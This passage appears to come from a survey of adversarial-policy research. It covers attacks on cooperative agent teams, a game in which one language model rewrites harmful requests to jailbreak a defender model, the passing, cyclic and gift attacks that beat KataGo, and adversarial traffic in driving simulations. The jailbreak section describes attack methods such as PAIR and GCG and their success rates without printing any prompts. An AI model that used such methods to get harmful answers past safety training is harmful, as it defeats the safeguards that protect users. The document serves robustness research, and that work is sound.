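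Other attackers join the victim's team. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) places one attacker in a cooperative team. A second learning agent finds which actions by the other members would harm the team most, and the attacker learns to steer them towards those actions. The method succeeded in StarCraft II, in simulated bodies whose parts have separate controllers, and against a swarm of real robots. In *CuDA2* (2024), the attackers can influence their teammates only by moving around or colliding with them. They earn extra reward for bringing the victims into unfamiliar states, where gaps in the victims' training are more likely.

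Peng and colleagues object that attackers can seldom gain control of a team member, and that a team may fail simply from losing a useful ally. In their experiments, a single member acting at random greatly increased the failure rate. As with self-sabotage, a traitor reveals a weakness in its teammates only if it does more damage than a member that does nothing or acts at random. Attacks that use bystanders need a similar comparison, because a neutral unit wandering through a battle could get in the way by accident.

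### Defences against these attacks

Wu and colleagues retrained their victims against the attacker alone. The victims then won more than 95% of games against it, but the runner won only 16% against an ordinary blocker, the same drawback that Gleave and colleagues had found. *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* retrained victims against both the attacker and ordinary opponents, and the runner's win rate against an ordinary blocker barely changed, from 60% to 59%.

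Retraining against a stronger attacker also makes a victim more robust. In StarCraft II, a victim retrained against the original attack won or tied 4% of its games against the newer, stronger attack. A victim retrained against the newer attack won or tied 89% of its games against that attack and 99% against the original.

All these tests use attackers trained before the victim improved. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, warn that a new attacker can get around such a defence, and show that repeated retraining can fail to converge even in simple games. Their method searches for a Nash equilibrium instead. They prove that training approaches an equilibrium in the limit, though this gives no guarantee for a network after a limited amount of training. They also report that the resulting agents resisted known attacks better than agents trained by self-play.

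Peng and colleagues tested this defence in a StarCraft II duel between two single soldiers. It raised the victim's win rate under attack from 4% to 82%, but the rate fell to 38% when they changed the number of attackers and retrained them. The theory covers two players with opposite interests, so it doesn't extend to a group of bystanders. With a defence designed for altered observations, the victim won 6% of its games under attack. On a different map, ordinary retraining raised the win rate under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered the win rate without interference from 95% to 35%.

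*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) gives another guarantee, that the protagonist converges to the most robust policy under mild conditions. Its two players learn at very different speeds, much as in the double-loop algorithm for linear systems. The paper leaves the case of several independent attackers to future work.

Population training can vary the environment as well as the opponents. The method in Samvelyan's thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024) keeps a collection of opponents and, for each one, a list of the environments in which the protagonist falls furthest short of what it could achieve. Training concentrates on the worst combinations. Choosing the hardest opponent and the hardest environment separately can miss these combinations, because an opponent that is harmless in an open arena may be dangerous among walls. The thesis compares the resulting agents with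 others through matches in Laser Tag and car racing, but these matches don't measure how exploitable the agents are.

### Language models as attacker and defender

A user who tries to get a harmful answer from a chatbot has only one kind of legal action, which is to write a prompt. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train one language model to do this while a second learns to respond safely. (Casper and colleagues had attacked the language model GPT-2 by altering its activations, which no ordinary user can do.)

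Each round starts with a request that is either harmful or benign. The attacker rewrites it without changing its meaning, and the defender answers the new version. The defender should comply with benign requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information. A third model judges which of two answers is better.

Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one. The attacker must therefore make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, which is the error the defender needs to unlearn. The researchers chose not to make the game zero-sum because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good deflection.

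The table shows how often attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, produced a harmful answer. Self-RedTeam is an earlier, zero-sum method in which a single model plays both roles.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts from HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| Fixed prompts from WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| PAIR, which adapts readable prompts to the model | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
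| GCG, which uses the weights to find unreadable text | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| The new method's own attacker, ten attempts | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

The model kept its general abilities and still complied with 94% of the benign requests in WildJailbreak. The same training reduced the compliance of Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, on those requests from 99% to 70%, though its compliance rose slightly on a second test.

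The attacker's learning contributed less than some other parts of the method. With an attacker that learned only the required format, the rate of harmful answers rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak and from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench. When the judge scored each answer separately instead of comparing two, the rates on the two benchmarks rose to 30.8% and 14.1%.

Like a natural-action adversary, the attacker can do only what any user can. If the defender stays fixed, finding the most effective prompts is again an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Restricting the attacker to legal actions also limits the defender's protection, as it did for the robot at the doors. The attacker wrote readable text, and the new method did no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG's unreadable strings.

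The game differs from a Markov game in other respects. Each round consists of one prompt and one answer, so the players' actions do not lead to a new state in which they act again, as they would in a longer conversation. The rewards depend on a judge's opinion, which the players may learn to exploit, whereas the runner's reward depends on whether it crosses the line. The game is also not zero-sum, so it has no minimax value from which to calculate exploitability, and researchers measure the rate of successful attacks instead.

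The order of moves also matters. The defender reads the prompt before it answers, whereas the robot at the doors had to randomise because it couldn't see which door the opponent would block. As long as the prompt makes clear what kind of request it is, the best answer doesn't depend on who wrote the prompt or why. Paulus and colleagues use this to prove that their game has a single equilibrium, provided each player can choose its response to every input separately. A neural network can't do that, because training on one prompt also changes its answers to others. In practice, the attacker's role is to choose which of the many possible prompts the defender trains on.

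## Attacks on released superhuman Go programs and the defences tried

The humanoids that Gleave and colleagues attacked were clumsy by human standards, so more skilled agents might not have shared their weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacking programs beat KataGo even when it played far better than any human professional, although human amateurs could beat the attacking programs.

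In Go, two players, one with black stones and one with white, take turns to place a stone on a 19-by-19 grid or pass. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, or eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Two passes in a row end the game, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

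### How KataGo learns and plays

KataGo's neural network takes a board position, suggests promising moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. A tree search then plays out the promising moves, uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to, and chooses a better move than the network would alone. KataGo plays millions of games against itself in this way, and the network learns to predict the moves the search chose and the eventual winner. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview from March 2026, the program's developer describes this as a feedback loop in which a better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search provides better moves for the network to learn from.

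Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. After training for only 513 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), an early version had beaten ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. The network Wang and colleagues attacked had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days. They estimate that without search it played like one of Europe's hundred best players, and that with 4096 visits, or positions examined before each move, it played much better than the best humans.

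Go also gives an attacker fewer opportunities than a robot game does. A slight change in its movements can make a humanoid fall over, but an attack on a Go program has to make it choose an entirely wrong move. Self-play should already have exposed any weakness that was easy to find. But Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, too many for any program to play perfectly, so KataGo had to have some weaknesses.

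### Training an attacker on games against its victim

The attacker had grey-box access, which is available to anyone who can run a copy of the program. It could only place stones or pass, like any other player. An attack by Lan and others in 2022 had instead added two stones to the board before KataGo's turn, which no opponent could do.

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker much as KataGo itself had trained, with three changes.

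The attacker trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from positions where it was its turn to move. Learning from KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The attack also used a modified tree search. An ordinary search predicts the opponent's replies with the searching player's own network, so it undervalues traps. Suppose a move wins if the victim misses a threat and loses otherwise. If the attacker's network detects the threat, an ordinary search predicts that the victim will respond to it, and rejects the move. *Adversarial tree search* instead takes the victim's replies from the victim's own network. If that network misses the threat nine times in ten, the search gives the move about a 90% chance of winning.

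This search treats the victim as if it played its network's moves without searching. A more accurate version simulates the victim's search, but if the victim uses 4096 visits, each of its replies in the attacker's tree takes 4096 times as much computation. Wang and colleagues therefore mostly used the simpler version, with 600 visits per move for the attacker.

Finally, the researchers had to give an untrained attacker a chance of winning. It started from random weights, partly because it had no access to KataGo's weights and partly to encourage it to explore strategies other than good Go. At first, such an attacker loses practically every game to a strong program. It can still learn something from these losses, because KataGo's training method also teaches the network to predict details such as who will own each point at the end. The researchers also trained the attacker against early versions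 of KataGo first, and moved on to a later version, or one with more search, whenever its win rate passed a threshold.

### The passing trick

The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the victim's.

The attacker wins by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secures a small corner and leaves a few stones scattered across the rest of the board, which KataGo controls. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones are dead and remove them. But the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are common in computer Go, leave every stone on the board when the game ends, and an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones. When KataGo passes, the attacker passes too, which ends the game. The attacker's corner then counts in full, while much of KataGo's territory doesn't count.

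KataGo had trained under these rules, so passing was a mistake. But the mistake shows little about how well KataGo plays the rest of the game, and giving KataGo a small amount of search removes most of the danger. When KataGo had only 8 visits, the attacker won 15% of games with the search that used less compute and 88% when it simulated KataGo's search.

Wang and colleagues prevented this mistake with a simple rule that stops KataGo from passing while it still has a legal move outside territory that is permanently its own. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games. The patched version won 46% of its games against the unpatched one, so the rule weakened KataGo only slightly, if at all.

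### The cyclic attack

The researchers then repeated the attack against the patched program. The new attacker needed far more training (2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the victim's total) and found a much more serious weakness.

The cyclic attack lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, usually around a small group of the attacker's own. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside, fills its liberties and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo could save the ring if it responded in time, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move before it.

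| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4096 | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Unpatched | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but not enough to make it safe. The attacker played only 50 games against KataGo at ten million visits, so its true win rate could be between about 58% and 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable, since that much search takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. The attacker gained nothing from searching beyond 600 visits, so it does not win by looking further ahead than KataGo.

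If each side plays Black and White equally often, the adversary's 97.3% win rate is 47 percentage points above an even score, which gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability.

Any strange style of play might have confused KataGo, as with the humanoids, so Wang and colleagues also tried several simple handwritten strategies. One, playing White, won almost half its games against the unpatched network, but none worked well against the patched one. The attacker therefore had to learn the cyclic attack.

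They also looked for the error inside the network by comparing a position that contains a ring with one in which a single different stone breaks the ring. The network's activations were similar up to layer 25 but differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. A version of KataGo trained on cyclic positions differed from the original in the same channels. This evidence is more specific than the finding that the humanoids' activations were unusual, but it doesn't explain how the network arrives at its wrong judgement.

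### An attacker that loses to amateurs

The attacker beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals, but it is not a better Go player overall. Wang and colleagues trained it with 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, then showed its weakness by having it play humans. It lost to an amateur, and novices also beat it during a month on a public Go server.

The cyclic attack shows that a program can be far above human level against ordinary opponents and still lose to a very weak player with the right strategy. This non-transitivity conflicts with the influential argument of Czarnecki and others (2020) that games such as Go become more transitive as players improve. On that view, self-play might cycle between strategies while players are weak, but a program as strong as KataGo should lose only to stronger players.

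The attack also works to some extent on programs it never trained against. The attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win practically no games against such opponents. The attacker was at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's.

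Humans can adapt the attack better than the attacking program can. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the research, studied the program's games and then used its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program that another person ran on an online Go server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero even when each used 100,000 search visits per move. Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt in the same way.

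FineArt is not open to the public, so an attacker does not always need access to the target program. The attacker can find a weakness in a program that anyone can download and then try it on a similar closed one.

### Approximate best response

At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues developed approximate best response, a method for measuring exploitability. It also searches with the help of the victim's network and gradually increases how much the victim searches. Wang and colleagues instead wanted to find out how a particular weakness works.

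Their curriculum also included earlier versions of the victim, and they patched the first weakness before looking for another. Without the patch, they might never have found the cyclic attack, because an attacker that already wins almost every game by the passing trick can gain little reward by changing its strategy.

Timbers and colleagues attacked a private Go-playing replica of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose method KataGo builds on. Their attacker won 90% of its games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. At 800 visits, according to Wang and colleagues, the replica played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman. KataGo at ten million visits is clearly superhuman. The different win rates do not show which method is better, because the victims and the amounts of training differed.

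Both methods need a long training run for each victim. Samvelyan contrasts them with MADRID, which searches for game situations where the victim plays badly instead of training an attacker.

### Hand-written positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more variations of the attack. He kept it small so that KataGo would not become weaker in normal games.

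The defence worked against the original attacker. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, reports that a network from May 2023 won 94.1% of its games against that attacker without search, and all 50 games with 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues gave the attacker another 1,155 GPU-days of training against KataGo networks trained to resist its attack. It then won 47% of its games against them at 4096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, still by capturing a ring but with slightly different moves. The defensive training had taught KataGo to counter one version of the attack, but not to recognise rings in general.

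Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined this defence further and tried two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They considered Go a favourable place to look for robustness because the program is already far better than humans and its opponents have only a limited choice of moves. Go is also zero-sum, so playing well does not fundamentally conflict with being hard to exploit. The table shows how attackers trained against each defended program performed.

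| Defence | Attack | Win rate with less search by the victim | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 visits | – |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% at 4096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | – | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of hardening | Cyclic, last attacker of the series | – | 42% at 65,536 |
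| Nine rounds of hardening | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4096 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | – | 78% at 65,536 |

The network from May 2024 had trained on hand-written positions for more than twice as long as the one from May 2023. In February 2024, David Wu had also added positions from the two new attacks on the December network. The next attacker still won more than half its games at 65,536 visits by aiming for a larger, more elongated ring. The original attacker never beat this kind of hardened program, but further training, using 8% of the compute spent on the defence, raised its win rate to as high as 92%.

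### The gift attack

To find different weaknesses, Tseng and colleagues trained one attacker from an early version of the cyclic attacker that had not yet learned to use rings. It found a new way to win after training with 6% of the compute used to train the victim.

The attack depends on the superko rule, which prevents endless repetition by forbidding any move that would recreate an earlier position. KataGo needlessly gives the attacker two stones, as if it could capture one back at once. The rule forbids that capture, which lets a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survive. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained with the rule and one of its network's inputs marks the moves the rule forbids.

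David Wu suggested in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the research team's account of the defences, that the network had learned to treat the shape the attacker sets up as always harmless. This could happen because the shape often occurs in normal games without causing harm, and the superko rule hardly ever affects the best move. When he changed the superko setting in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same.

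The mistake becomes visible after two or three moves, so search corrects it much more easily than a mistake about cyclic groups. It matters mainly because training on cyclic groups could not have prevented it, so a program that withstands every known attack may still have an unrelated weakness that nobody has looked for.

### Nine rounds of attack and hardening

Gleave and colleagues had hardened their runner once and then beaten it with a new attacker. Tseng and colleagues repeated the cycle nine times with KataGo:

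1. Train the program further, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results against that attacker stop improving.
2. Freeze the program and train the attacker further until it wins most of its games, or until it has used up its compute budget.
3. Return to step 1 with the new attacker.

Unlike David Wu's defence, this one requires no hand-written positions, and attacks make up a far larger share of the training.

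The defence worked against the attackers in the series. At 256 visits per move, each version of the program quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had just trained against, and it still beat all the earlier ones. But it rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though the attackers played Go very badly, and it remained weak at four visits per move.

The attackers kept finding new versions of the same attack by varying the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. A human would find all of these about equally easy to handle, but what the program learned against one version did not carry over to the next.

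The ninth attacker won 42% of its games against the final program at 65,536 visits, after training with 26% as much compute as the program had used. It also beat all the earlier versions, including three that had seemed robust only because their own attackers got stuck in training and did badly. Those three cases show that a failed attack can be weak evidence of a program's robustness.

The program had influenced that attacker's development over nine rounds, so Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. It too found a cyclic attack, using less than 5% of the program's compute. It won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, which already makes it well above human level, but only 4% at 4096 visits, and more training hardly helped. A third attacker, trained from the finished cyclic attacker, also failed against heavy search.

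Hardening had therefore given KataGo some protection at high search. An attacker that learned to beat the original program at low search soon beat it at high search too, but only the attacker from the long series beat the hardened program at both. An outsider with a modest budget could beat the hardened program when it played quickly, but would probably have failed when it searched longer.

Most of the compute in the series went to the attackers, which took 18 times as much as the hardening. Because defending against a known attack takes little compute, Tseng and colleagues think a program might become fully robust if it could train against enough attacks. That would require a way to generate varied attacks with much less compute, or a program that learns more from each attack.

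### A program with a different kind of network

All the programs known to lose to the cyclic attack probably used convolutional networks. In each layer of such a network, a point's value depends only on nearby points, so information takes many layers to cross the board. David Wu suggested that these networks judge a group's safety by a local method that fails on large groups. A ring would be especially difficult, because each small section of it looks like part of an ordinary chain of stones.

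Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate any two parts of the board within a single layer. The program learned only from its own games, so it could not inherit the weakness from a convolutional program. After 563 GPU-days of training, it was weaker than KataGo at the same speed, but they estimated that it matched the best humans at 32,768 visits. It won two of its three games against professionals.

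The cyclic attack still worked against the new program. An attacker trained further against this program won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits, and even the original attacker, which had not trained against it, won 2.5% at 512 visits. The program misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, so the length of the ring cannot be the only problem.

A mixture of the two designs seems to do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with one in which three of the ten were transformer blocks. Both learned from a million games by strong human players. Each then played 720 games against the original cyclic attacker, starting from 24 positions in which a ring had already formed. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games and the mixed network lost 24%. The mixed network also played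 better in general.

This shows that a network's design affects how well it judges rings. Nobody trained a new attacker against the mixed network, so its robustness is unknown. The hand-written positions also gave KataGo an excellent record against the original attacker, but that protection failed as soon as the attacker could adapt.

### Why the weakness persists

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness. As in the humanoid games, both players may have missed the same tactic. If both wrongly rate a ring of stones as safe, neither tries to capture it, so training doesn't correct the error.

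Self-play cannot be the whole explanation, because the convolutional network of Ju and colleagues learned from human games and still misjudged rings. Rings hardly ever came up in its training or in KataGo's. Their scarcity in training is therefore a better explanation than self-play, although self-play doesn't make them more common.

In the interview with Go Magic, David Wu gives an example of how a network can misjudge a group. Players usually judge whether an eye is real by the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent controls two or more, the eye is normally false and will not protect the group. But a group that loops back on itself can survive with two eyes that look false by this test. Humans also find this confusing at first, but most understand it after a few examples. A network that has rarely encountered such groups applies the usual test and gets the wrong answer.

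Even training on many examples may not be enough. In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, David Wu lists ways rings can differ, such as their size, the number and kind of eyes, the liberties of every group involved, and whether the group inside is alive. These combine into an enormous number of cases. Self-play covers the corresponding cases for ordinary groups reasonably well, but the network does not seem to apply what it learned from them to rings. Wu adds that each attacker settles on one or two flaws, more or less by chance, and stops searching once it wins, so training against it leaves the other flaws in place.

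The network's design plays a smaller part. KataGo failed even though it has long had a mechanism, absent from the original AlphaZero, that gathers information from the whole board within one layer. KataGo's *Extra Networks* warns that a network with only six blocks cannot process the whole board at once and may be unusually weak in fights between large groups. A network probably has to process the whole ring at once to judge it correctly, but the vision transformer shows that this is not sufficient.

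Limited search explains the least about why these attacks work. Search corrects a network's error only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. In the gift attack, those positions are two or three moves away. In the cyclic attack, the network may evaluate the ring as safe until a move before the capture, so it repeats the error in nearly every position that the search examines. By the time the search reaches the capture, it is often too late to save the ring.

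### Three measures of robustness

Because a perfect Go program is unattainable, Tseng and colleagues propose three weaker standards of robustness. A program is *human robust* if no opponent can make it play a losing blunder that a human would have avoided. It has *training-compute robustness* if training a successful attacker takes a lot of compute. It has *inference-compute robustness* if it can overcome its weaknesses efficiently by searching more during play.

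None of the defended programs was human robust. All of them allowed captures that people can easily learn to prevent, and Pelrine carried out several of the new attacks himself.

Robustness, measured by the compute needed to train a successful attacker, improved. The original cyclic attacker needed about 2,200 GPU-days to win almost every game at 4096 visits, whereas the separately trained attacker used about 1,400 against the nine-times-hardened program and still failed at that level. The new attacker used less than 5% of its target's training compute, compared with 14% for the original attacker, which makes the hardened program look easier to beat. These percentages can mislead because the hardened program's training included nine rounds of attackers and used far more compute than the original program's.

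The amount of search matters just as much. Against the same opponent, the hardened program looks very weak at 512 visits and nearly safe at 4,096, so a win rate is hard to interpret without the number of visits. The benefit of extra search also depends on the attack. More search protected well against the gift attack and the separately trained cyclic attacker, but much less against the attackers that still won around half their games at 65,536 visits.

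The three measures also apply outside Go, but "a blunder that a human would have avoided" only works for tasks that humans can judge. Timbers and colleagues had likewise suggested considering an attacker's training as well as exploitability.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that other training methods may do better by these standards. One is to train a population of players. Another is to approximate a Nash equilibrium, as DeepNash does in Stratego, a board game whose tree of possible games is $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's. A third option is to keep updating the program while an attacker learns to beat it, so that the victim is no longer frozen. They did not test any of these on Go.

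### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has continued to train on hand-written positions. David Wu told Go Magic in 2026 that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable in such positions. There are so many possible combinations that he expects some large ring with the right details will still defeat KataGo.

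The protection also depends on which network a player uses, and two equally strong networks can differ in how easily an attacker beats them. KataGo's list of extra networks includes one that outside users trained privately in 2024. As of April 2025, it was about as strong as the official networks in normal games, or slightly stronger, but according to the list it may lack later corrections of blind spots.

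The biggest recent change to KataGo is its use of transformer networks. According to its training website, the project released its first official transformers in July 2026 and began using them for self-play in August. A transformer is now the strongest network in the main training run. The developers believe training problems are still holding the transformers back, so they expect further gains.

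These networks are much stronger than the vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained, and KataGo's training data now contain many cyclic positions. Both should make an attack harder. But the earlier experiment gives no reason to expect a transformer to remove the weakness by itself, and every defended network that Tseng and colleagues attacked lost to a newly trained opponent. No one appears to have published a test of this kind on a KataGo network released after May 2024, so it is unclear how much compute an attack on the current program would take.

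KataGo's published ratings do not measure its resistance to the cyclic attack either, because they come from games between KataGo networks. The developers include varied networks to limit rock-paper-scissors effects, but these networks also evaluate the ring of stones as safe, so their play is not directed at capturing it. KataGo gained strength for years in such games while the cyclic weakness remained.

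## Driving studies in which the adversary is traffic or a disturbance

Other road users are agents with legal actions, so an adversary in a driving study can control a nearby car. A dynamics adversary can instead control disturbances such as wind, tyre grip, and errors in the steering or brakes. A self-driving car has to cope with both traffic and disturbances, but researchers have mostly trained against one at a time.

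### Steering and acceleration errors on an empty road

*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes training a simulated car to keep its lane or change lanes on a straight three-lane road. A dynamics adversary could add errors of up to 20% of the car's maximum steering and acceleration (4 degrees and 0.6 metres per second squared). There was no other traffic, so a crash meant leaving the road.

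The experiments varied the adversary's reward and the opponents that each player trained against. In the zero-sum version, the adversary gained exactly what the driver lost. In the partly cooperative version, it also earned 3 points per time step for keeping the steering error below its limit, and another 3 for keeping the acceleration error below its limit. In the method of Pinto and colleagues, each player trains against the latest version of its opponent. In neural fictitious self-play, the alternative, an extra network learns to imitate the average of a player's past behaviour, and the other player learns a best response to that average.

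Ma and colleagues compared all four combinations with ordinary training. Their tests included random errors, a newly trained adversary, and cars that differed from the one used in training. One could turn its wheels only 4.5 degrees per time step, which imitated the slow steering of a real test vehicle.

Only the combination of the cooperative reward and averaged opponents did well throughout. It never crashed against the new adversary, and with the altered cars it was safer but slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The other three combinations did poorly on both safety and efficiency, often worse than training with no adversary.

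Ma and colleagues think the adversary became too strong for the driver to recover. In a zero-sum game, the largest permitted error is almost always the most harmful, so the adversary is rewarded for applying it even while the driver is still weak. The driver then fails early and settles on a poor policy. They also noticed that an adversary that always applies the maximum error is predictable, so the driver overfits to it. Vinitsky and colleagues later found the same weakness by swapping adversaries between runs. The driving experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, and with only one trained network per method, chance may account for part of the difference.

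Another explanation is that the cooperative reward may have been large enough to remove most of the adversary's incentive to cause crashes, which is a much bigger change than moderating its strength. The driver can earn at most 3.5 points per time step, so an adversary that respects both limits earns at least 2.5 points for every step the car stays on the road. Forcing the car off the road earns 11 points once and ends the run. The adversary therefore does better by keeping the car on the road unless less than about a quarter of a second remains.

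### A lead car that searches for rule violations

In *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020) let the adversary drive the lead car. They replaced its reward with a formal rule that the following car must never hit the lead car or drive backwards. They wrote the rule in temporal logic, which can also express conditions that are awkward to put into a reward, such as a ban on overtaking on the right except in congested traffic.

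A program called a falsifier searches for situations in which the driver breaks the rule. It can choose the lead car's starting position, initial speed and acceleration over 20 seconds on a straight, single-lane road. It scores each simulated run by how far the driver stayed from a violation, with a negative score for a violation. It then keeps the lowest-scoring runs, samples new ones like them, and repeats.

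The researchers trained a braking assistant and an adaptive cruise control, with ten random seeds per method. The simulator was built on CommonRoad, a set of driving benchmarks. One baseline trained only with lead cars from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. The other used Pinto and colleagues' alternating procedure, but its adversary drove the lead car instead of applying forces. The table gives collision rates over 28,037 test scenarios.

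| System and test traffic | No adversary | Learned adversary | Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking assistant, recorded traffic | 4.59% | 2.70% | 0.015% |
| Braking assistant, random traffic | 6.05% | 3.59% | 0.025% |
| Cruise control, recorded traffic | 0.24% | 0.17% | 0% |
| Cruise control, random traffic | 0.33% | 0.26% | 0% |

The cruise control results are more convincing than the braking assistant's. The braking assistant's reward had no penalty for driving slowly, so a car that stopped and stayed still would have had a perfect record. The cruise control avoided every collision even though it lost reward for falling behind the lead car.

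Wang and colleagues attribute the falsifier's advantage to its focus on dangerous situations, whereas a learned adversary looks for any low-reward situation. This explanation doesn't fit the braking assistant, which lost reward only for collisions and reversing, so both adversaries had the same goal. The falsifier had the further advantage of choosing the lead car's starting position. Its score also distinguished a near miss from a safe run, while the learned adversary gained nothing until a violation occurred. The experiment therefore supports the search method as a whole but does not isolate the benefit of the formal rule.

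The researchers also did not test the finished drivers against a new falsifier, because they expected any driver to score badly in such scenarios. The low collision rates were measured in ordinary and random traffic, and the drivers' exploitability remains unknown.

### Trajectories close to recorded traffic

A lead car on a straight road has few ways to behave unrealistically. At a junction, an adversary could steer into the victim at full speed, which would teach the victim little. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents a method called ADV-0 that keeps the adversary close to normal driving. The adversary controls the path of one car in the scene, and training works as follows:

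1. A model trained on real traffic proposes 32 paths for the adversary's car.
2. A quick geometric calculation estimates the driver's return for each path. It compares the path with up to five of the driver's recent runs through the same scene and checks for progress and overlapping vehicles.
3. The method picks a path at random, strongly favouring those with low estimated returns, and the driver trains against it.
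4. At intervals, the traffic model learns from pairs of paths to make the more harmful one more likely. A penalty discourages it from moving far from the original model.

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The ideal adversary would choose a path $Y$ with a probability proportional to

$$P_{\text{traffic}}(Y)\,\exp\left(-J(Y)/\tau\right),$$

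where $P_{\text{traffic}}(Y)$ is the path's probability in normal traffic, $J(Y)$ is the driver's return and $\tau$ is a temperature. Suppose a normal path has a probability of 0.9 and leaves the driver a return of 50, while a dangerous one has a probability of 0.1 and leaves 30. At $\tau = 10$, the adversary takes the dangerous path 45% of the time. A path that never occurs in the traffic model keeps a probability of zero, however harmful it would be.

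The experiments used the MetaDrive simulator and 500 nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, 400 for training and 100 for testing. One baseline trained on the recorded traffic alone, and another trained on handwritten manoeuvres such as aggressive cut-ins. A third, CAT, picks the proposed path most likely to cause a collision but doesn't update the traffic model. The table gives the percentage of test runs that ended in a crash, averaged over six learning algorithms with five seeds each.

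| Training | Recorded traffic | CAT's attacks | ADV-0's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9 | 36.8 | 37.4 |
| Handwritten attacks | 20.1 | 31.1 | 33.1 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| ADV-0 without step 4 | 16.7 | 29.9 | 31.7 |
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 27.1 | 28.9 |

Drivers trained with ADV-0 crashed least in every column, and they handled CAT's attacks better than the drivers trained on those attacks. They still crashed about one time in six in recorded traffic. On a further set of dangerous or unusual recorded scenes, in which simulated cars reacted to the driver, they had a near miss in 63% of runs, compared with 83% for drivers trained with CAT and 90% for drivers trained on recorded traffic.

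Continually updating the adversary seems to reduce crashes. In a comparison that used a single learning algorithm, the researchers adapted the traffic model once, to the untrained driver, and then left it fixed. Drivers trained this way crashed in 37.8% of runs, compared with 34.4% for drivers trained without an adversary and 25.5% for those trained with full ADV-0. Results were also worse when the adversary always chose the most harmful path than when its choice was partly random. The researchers suggest that an adversary that always chooses the most harmful path overwhelms the driver early on, much as Ma and colleagues had supposed.

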